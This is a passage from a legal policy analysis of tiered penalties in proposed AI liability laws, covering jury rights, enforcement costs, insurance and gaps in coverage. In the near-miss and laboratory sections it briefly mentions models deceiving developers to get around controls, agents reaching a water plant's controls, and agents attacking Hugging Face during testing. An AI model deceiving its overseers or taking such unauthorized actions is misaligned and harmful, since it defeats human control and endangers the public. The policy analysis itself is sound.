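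This keeps the first step cheap but makes the penalty easier to resist. Now that companies know the orders do not bind them, more may refuse to pay and wait for a suit. The Justice Department might decline to bring one because it has other priorities. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could let an agency bring its own suits, or let companies choose between a hearing at the agency and a jury trial. When the penalty is small, many companies would presumably choose the hearing, since it costs less and attracts less attention.

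*Jarkesy* may affect the two tiers differently. The Court has let agencies decide cases without a jury when a statute creates a duty unlike anything in traditional law, but securities fraud did not qualify because it closely resembles ordinary fraud. Recklessly injuring somebody or lying about a model's dangers also has a traditional counterpart, while a duty to file a safety report has no obvious one. An agency might therefore keep the power to impose a base penalty for a missing report, while aggravated cases would go to a jury.

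That is uncertain, because the Court also said it would apply the exception with care, and lower courts have relied on *Jarkesy* to reject more than penalties. In September 2026 a federal appeals court cancelled a Labor Department order requiring BNSF, the railway from the fingerprint case, to pay damages to a worker it had fired. Chief Judge Colloton (2026) wrote that the department's in-house proceedings had violated the railway's right to a jury.

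California's and New York's frontier AI laws avoid the Seventh Amendment problem. The states' attorneys general already have to sue in court, and the amendment does not apply to state courts.

### Do jurors bend the facts near a threshold?

A steep jump in penalties between tiers could distort jurors' findings about which tier applies. A juror who thinks the victims deserve more money might call a careless company reckless, and one who thinks the heavier penalty is excessive might call a reckless company careless.

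Nguyen and colleagues tested something similar in the last part of their experiment with 199 mock jurors. After the jurors had divided the fault for an AI accident between the victim, the company and the user, some learned a rule with a sharp threshold. Under one rule, a victim who is at least 50 percent at fault gets nothing. Under another, a defendant who is at least 51 percent at fault may have to pay the whole award. The other jurors learned only rules under which payments change gradually. Everyone then divided the fault again while a calculator showed who would pay what.

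Participants crossed a threshold in only 10 of 258 verdicts (3.9 percent) under the sharp rules and 3 of 131 (2.3 percent) under the gradual ones. After adjusting for participants' starting positions, the researchers estimated that the sharp rules raised the share of verdicts on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). None of the four sharp rules had a clear effect on its own.

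Among the participants who did cross the threshold, one lowered the victim's share from 50 to 49 percent and repeated the same explanation almost word for word. Another raised the company's share from 10 to exactly 51 percent, assuming the company had promised to keep data safe, though the scenario mentioned no such promise. Those who explained their changes gave reasons about the facts and did not mention the money. An appeals court reading such reasons could not tell that the threshold had influenced them.

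The experiment tested how people assign percentages of fault in unintentional accidents, so it is only indirect evidence about recklessness. The participants also worked alone online, and no real person's compensation depended on their answers. Best and Donohue found a similar pattern in real verdicts. Juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50 percent of the fault in states where that would end the victim's claim, though those states may differ in other ways.

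Recklessness is a vaguer finding than a percentage, so juries can probably distort it more easily and with less chance of being caught. The temptation should be greatest under a recklessness-only rule, where the victim gets nothing unless the jury finds recklessness. Under a tiered rule, a sympathetic jury can give the victim the base amount without stretching the facts. Legislators can reduce the temptation further by avoiding very large jumps between tiers. BIPA's higher tier is five times its lower one, whereas the top bank penalty is 200 times the base.

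They could also keep jurors from learning the penalty for each finding. In *Rogers*, the first jury decided only the number of violations and BNSF's state of mind, and the judge calculated the amount from those findings. If a jury must also set the amount, as the judge later ruled, its members will know how much money is at stake.

### Who pays for the proof?

The table compares what each side must prove under these laws, and who pays the lawyers.

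| Law | Lower tier | Extra proof for the higher tier | Who pays to enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIPA | Claimant proves a violation and negligence | Claimant proves recklessness or intent | Claimants' lawyers, who can recover their fees from a losing company |
| Robocall act | Claimant proves the call; caller must prove consent | Claimant proves wilfulness or knowledge | Claimants' lawyers, usually for a share of the damages |
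| Copyright | Owner proves ownership and copying; infringer must prove innocence to pay less | Owner proves wilfulness | Each side, though the judge can make the loser pay |
| Local Law 144 | City proves that the law covered the software and that a duty was not met | No state-of-mind tier | The city |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Attorney general proves a breach | No state-of-mind tier | The state |

In the first three laws, the claimant chooses whether to pay for the higher tier. The choice depends on the number of claims in the case (N), the chance of success (r), the extra money per claim (d) and the cost of the investigation (c). Proving recklessness is worthwhile if

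N × r × d > c

Suppose investigating what a company's managers knew costs $500,000 and has a 30 percent chance of succeeding. With BIPA's extra $4,000 per person, the investigation pays for itself only if at least 417 people share its cost. The aggravated tier is therefore mostly useful to class actions, regulators and people with very large losses. Someone with one small claim will take the base amount, even from a company that was clearly reckless.

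A badly designed statute can make the lower tier more expensive to enforce than the higher one. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, people harmed by a careless error in a credit report must prove their actual loss. If the violation was wilful, which includes recklessness, they can instead collect $100 to $1,000 without proving any loss, plus punitive damages. This gives them a reason to allege recklessness even when carelessness describes the error better.

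Federal courts also limit the savings from fixed sums by requiring plaintiffs to show concrete harm. The credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly marked more than 8,000 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that 6,332 of them could not sue in federal court, because TransUnion had not sent the false information to anyone and so had not concretely harmed them. Members of the public would likewise struggle to sue an AI developer in federal court just for failing to file a report, so a federal statute would need a public agency to enforce that kind of base duty. State courts can be more lenient about who can sue, as they are in Illinois.

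Linking the tiers can also make the base tier more expensive to enforce than it would be alone. A developer might pay a $1 million penalty for a missing test without argument if no further penalty could follow. If the finding could also lead to a $10 million penalty for recklessness, the developer has reason to contest whether the test was missing, whether the duty applied and whether the state counted the violations correctly.

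One remedy is to let companies pay the base penalty without admitting anything, and to bar the state and claimants from using the payment, though not the underlying documents, as evidence of recklessness. But the payment should count as a warning if the same company skips the test again. Otherwise, large developers could keep paying $1 million each time they release a model instead of running the test.

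## Which harms and which actors would still escape?

Most gaps in a tiered rule come from how the base duty is worded, so legislators can close them by rewording it. Rewording won't close the gaps that arise when nobody can identify the company responsible, no court can reach it, or the damage is more than any company could pay.

### Small harms and near misses

Setting a minimum level of harm excludes many harms. Under the ARCH Act, separate deaths count towards the threshold of 100 only if one developer's models caused them. If chatbots from two companies each caused 60 suicides in a year, neither company would owe anything under the act. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, has a lower threshold. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, it defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property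 damage, in a single incident, so even 1,000 separate suicides would not qualify.

A base tier with no minimum closes this gap. The price is a large number of small claims, as Illinois had with fingerprints.

A near miss would escape a harm-based duty because it causes no harm. If a developer's agents reached the controls of a water plant and the plant's engineers disconnected them before anything happened, the developer would owe nothing. A duty to report works better here because it depends on the developer's conduct rather than on harm. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report losing control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives them to get around its controls. A developer that broke the reporting rules could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation.

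The EU's rules are less clear. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the act's definition of a "serious incident" was written for AI systems and fits the underlying frontier models poorly. The European Commission's guidelines extend it to serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding.

An aggravated tier can also apply when nobody is injured. The Clean Water Act's offence of knowing endangerment requires danger but not actual harm, and the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly put someone in danger of death or serious injury. A manager who ignored a warning that agents were getting online could therefore face the heavier penalty even if engineers stopped the agents in time.

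### Lost money, reputation and peace of mind

American courts rarely let people recover purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness. In 2015 a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes for months, and local businesses lost their customers. The California Supreme Court held in 2019 that the businesses could not recover their lost income in negligence, partly because it saw no workable way to limit such claims.

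The ARCH Act leaves a similar gap. If a model helped thieves take $5 billion from savings accounts, the savers would have to argue that their loss was property damage or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act also omits damage to reputation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal.

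Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act, from March 2026, would go much further by letting people claim for financial harm, reputational injury and psychological anguish, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). A base tier that broad might make a developer liable whenever someone loses money on its AI's bad investment advice.

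One compromise would follow existing law, which covers more kinds of loss as fault increases. Victims of fraud can recover lost money, and victims of outrageous conduct can recover for severe distress if the defendant was at least reckless. A tiered statute could limit the base tier to physical injury and property damage, and cover financial and emotional losses only in the aggravated tier. People who suffer financial or emotional losses from mere carelessness would then need other protection. Tran notes that major insurers are piloting policies for losses from chatbots' errors.

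### Harm that nobody can trace

Suppose malware shuts down a hospital's computers. Experts agree that a model from one of five companies wrote it, but they can't tell which. The hospital can't prove causation against any of them, so none would be liable under either tier.

Courts have occasionally relaxed this requirement. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman blamed her tumour on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, but could not tell which of about 200 manufacturers had made the pills. The California Supreme Court allowed her to claim from manufacturers in proportion to their share of the market. That was reasonable because the pills all had the same formula. AI models differ, so dividing the hospital's loss by market share would charge a developer with strong safeguards as much as a careless rival with the same market share.

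Sometimes the model is known but the design choice that caused the harm is not. A harm-based duty that requires no proof of a defect solves this problem. A base duty to keep logs would also make more harms traceable, and the state could penalise a developer for missing logs without knowing what they would have shown.

Victims of the remaining untraceable harms would need a compensation fund. The United States has one for oil spills, financed mainly by a fixed tax on each barrel. Trout (2025) warns in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that these funds do nothing to encourage care, because careful and careless companies pay the same tax. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, considers such funds reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

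### Models used only inside a laboratory

Product liability doesn't cover a model that its developer has never sold or distributed, but a model can cause harm during testing, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Both tiers can cover internal use if the duty does not depend on release. The ARCH Act's liability clause meets this condition because it does not mention release.

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The Secretary of Commerce could also order a developer to suspend or restrict internal use if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that broke such an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful breach would be a crime. Unlike the drafts compared earlier, the Act would give a single duty both a base penalty and a heavier one that depends on state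 of mind.

Somebody outside the company still has to find out what happened. Under the bill, the very largest developers would have to give a licensed verifier access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.

### Published and stolen weights

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can copy them and train away the model's safeguards. This matters because several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*).

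The ARCH Act makes a developer that publishes weights liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm that occurs within five years of publication. Suppose a company publishes a model in January 2027, and a terrorist later uses it to make a nerve agent that kills 150 people. The victims' families can sue under this clause if the attack happens in December 2031, but not if it happens in February 2032. They could try to use the act's general rule, which has no time limit, but a court would probably apply the more specific clause. The limit lets developers and insurers know when their exposure ends, but copies of the model remain usable after that date.

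Read literally, the act is harsher on a company whose weights are stolen than on one that deliberately publishes the same model. The five-year clause covers only developers that release their weights, so after a theft the general rule applies, with no time limit and no requirement of foreseeability. Mackenzie Arnold, in a statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office, suggested either strict liability for malicious use of both open and stolen weights or a duty to keep weights secure. A security duty could serve as a base tier if it required something definite, such as approval by two people before anyone copies the weights.

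The aggravated tier suits deliberate publication, because somebody approved it on a known date. Managers were reckless if they published a model without good reason after tests showed it could help make a nerve agent. But no penalty can retrieve the copies. For the most dangerous models, legislators would need to require developers to get a license before release. Something like this already happens informally. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, writes that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria.

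### Developers in other countries

The ARCH Act would apply whenever a victim lives in the state or people there can access the model, wherever the developer is. But a statute can't always give a state's courts power over a foreign company. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a metal-cutting machine made in England injured a worker's hand in New Jersey. The U.S. Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts could not hear his claim against the manufacturer, which had not directed its business at that state. A foreign developer that posts weights online and sells nothing in the state could make a similar argument. A claimant who wins also has to find assets from which to collect the damages.

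The same problem affects people outside the United States. Tran gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds and deploys a medical chatbot based on an American open model. If the chatbot gives bad advice, the company is the clearer target for liability, while the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

Neither tier works against a company that no court can reach, so legislators may have to make someone within reach pay instead. The EU's product liability directive lets victims claim from the importer when the manufacturer is outside the EU. The ARCH Act exempts deployers, so victims of an unreachable developer might have nobody to sue under it. Legislators could also require foreign developers to appoint a local representative and deposit money before selling in the country, but this would not stop people from publishing models anonymously.

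### Contracts that pass on the cost

A developer can be legally liable and still get someone else to pay. Suppose the refrigeration company builds its system on a frontier developer's model and agrees to reimburse the developer for any damages. If the fish wholesaler wins $400,000 from the developer, the refrigeration company pays it, and the developer has less reason to fix the model. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) objects to such contracts but gives no examples of them.

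Neither tier prevents companies from shifting liability through promises of reimbursement without a separate rule. The ARCH Act would void these promises, along with terms that force victims into arbitration or limit what they can claim. Its ban on reimbursement binds only the courts of the state that passes it and does not cover agreements between two frontier developers. Blackburn's draft would also make terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability unenforceable.

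Banning all reimbursement from customers could be unfair to developers. If a hospital ignores a model's safety instructions, the hospital should bear some of the cost. A statute could allow reimbursement to the extent the customer was at fault, but never for an aggravated penalty. American courts already generally refuse to enforce contracts that excuse a company from its own intentional wrongs.

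### Federal override of state law

According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main federal attempts to override state AI laws by early December 2026 were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these was a statute. The order, from December 2025, created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's first AI Act where they conflict with it. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, and EPIC says the same of the commission. Butler is right about the order, because a president cannot repeal a state law without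 authority from Congress or the Constitution.

Pressure may stop or change state AI laws even where the legal authority to override them is missing. A frontier AI bill in Utah failed in the state senate after the administration sent a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado rewrote its AI act before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department.

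The FRONTIER Act would override state law by stopping states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing, and incident reporting. It targets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, and that it went to committee on 23 July. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In November, Trahan called instead for a federal floor, which would let states keep stricter rules. Democrats take control of the House in January.

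The July version would remove mostly base duties, such as filing reports. Generally applicable state law would survive, including negligence and probably punitive damages. Nuclear power provides a precedent. Federal law controls nuclear safety, but in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) the Supreme Court held that a state-law award of punitive damages over plutonium contamination was still allowed. A state could therefore lose its AI-specific base tier, but juries could still award punitive damages, which work somewhat like an aggravated tier.

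### Losses too large for any company

No tier can make a company pay more than it has. Nuclear power had this problem from the start because insurers would not cover plants, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Each nuclear site now carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides what to do. The insurance covers suppliers as well as the operator, so victims don't depend on a supplier's ability to pay. Reactor owners have never had to make the shared contributions. Claims and legal costs from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident came to about $71 million.

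Trout wants developers to have strict, limited and exclusive liability for a narrow set of AI catastrophes that harm strangers. "Exclusive" means that victims can claim only from the developer, so insurers do not have to cover several companies for the same accident. A limit lowers premiums, and Trout thinks a high enough one would weaken safety efforts only slightly, because companies are unlikely to do much more to avoid an enormous loss than a very large one.

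Strict liability matters here because, under negligence, an insurer can reduce its costs by making fault harder to prove instead of preventing accidents. Trout cites research on cyber insurers that hired lawyers who hid damaging information. A single insurer for the whole industry might also want to keep the industry's usual safety practices undemanding, since courts deciding negligence often judge companies against them.

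Insurers don't always make their customers safer. Trout finds that they do so best when the risks are catastrophic, the clients are few and large, and the insurer is specialised. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs engineers to inspect plants and adjusts premiums based on what they find. Pollution insurance appears to reduce catastrophic spills and leaks, but it has done little to reduce small, frequent pollution, or has even made it worse. Insurers price known dangers fairly well, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the pandemic's business closures caught them unprepared. They also struggle to reduce deliberate misuse, which is a serious weakness for AI.

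Trout therefore recommends compulsory insurance of about $2 billion or more, only for the few leading developers. Policies could not exclude weapons or critical infrastructure, and a developer could not use an insurer that it owned alone. He estimates that $300 million of coverage would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, and that the market would probably fail beyond about $500 million. The developers would then have to form a mutual (an insurer they own together), or the government would have to make existing insurers share the risk.

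This would suit the base tier. The heavier penalty should fall outside both the insurance and the limit, or a developer that ignored a warning could owe no more than a careful one. Somebody must also bear losses above the limit, and Tran doubts whether taxpayers should do so for private AI companies when their products, unlike vaccines, do not clearly serve the public. Insurance is useless against a disaster that leaves nobody to compensate, so preventing one would depend on licensing or emergency orders.

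### Small deployers and open research

Closing every gap would burden people who pose little danger. A clinic that uses an AI scheduling tool can't test the underlying model, and a $1 million penalty could put the clinic out of business. A researcher who publishes model weights for others to study can't monitor how people use those weights for five years.

Drafters have responded with exemptions. The ARCH Act exempts deployers, toolmakers and accredited universities, and covers only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. The FRONTIER Act places more duties on larger developers, and requires annual audits only of those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have revenues above $50 million. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, argued that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", as quoted in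 Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

These exemptions answer much of the objection, but some are badly drawn. The institute's product liability bill covers deployers and treats anyone who "maintains, or controls" a frontier model as a developer, so a startup that adapts an open model could count as its manufacturer. The computing threshold, by contrast, misses dangerous models that need less computing to train. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds, but its summary mentions no power to lower them.

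A tiered statute can exempt small deployers and researchers from the base tier only. A small clinic would then owe nothing for an honest mistake, but it could still owe the heavier penalty if it knew its AI tool was cancelling urgent appointments and kept using it.

### The gaps and what would close them

| Gap | Tier that helps | Other tool needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm below a catastrophe threshold | Base, if it has no minimum | Incident reporting, to reveal patterns |
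| Near misses | Both, if the duty covers conduct | Incident reporting |
| Harm nobody can trace | Base, but only for missing logs | Compensation fund |
| Purely financial or emotional loss | Aggravated | Insurance for careless errors |
| Models used only in a laboratory | Both, if the duty does not depend on release | Incident reporting and outside inspection |
| Published weights | Aggravated, for reckless release | Licensing before release |
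| Stolen weights | Base, for definite security measures | Incident reporting |
| Foreign developers beyond the courts' reach | Neither | Licensing with a local deposit; a fund |
| Contracts that pass on liability | Neither | Limits on reimbursement |
| Federal override of state duties | Neither, though state punitive damages may survive | A federal tiered rule, or a floor that states can exceed |
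| Losses too large for any company | Neither | Compulsory insurance and a shared fund; licensing for the worst risks |
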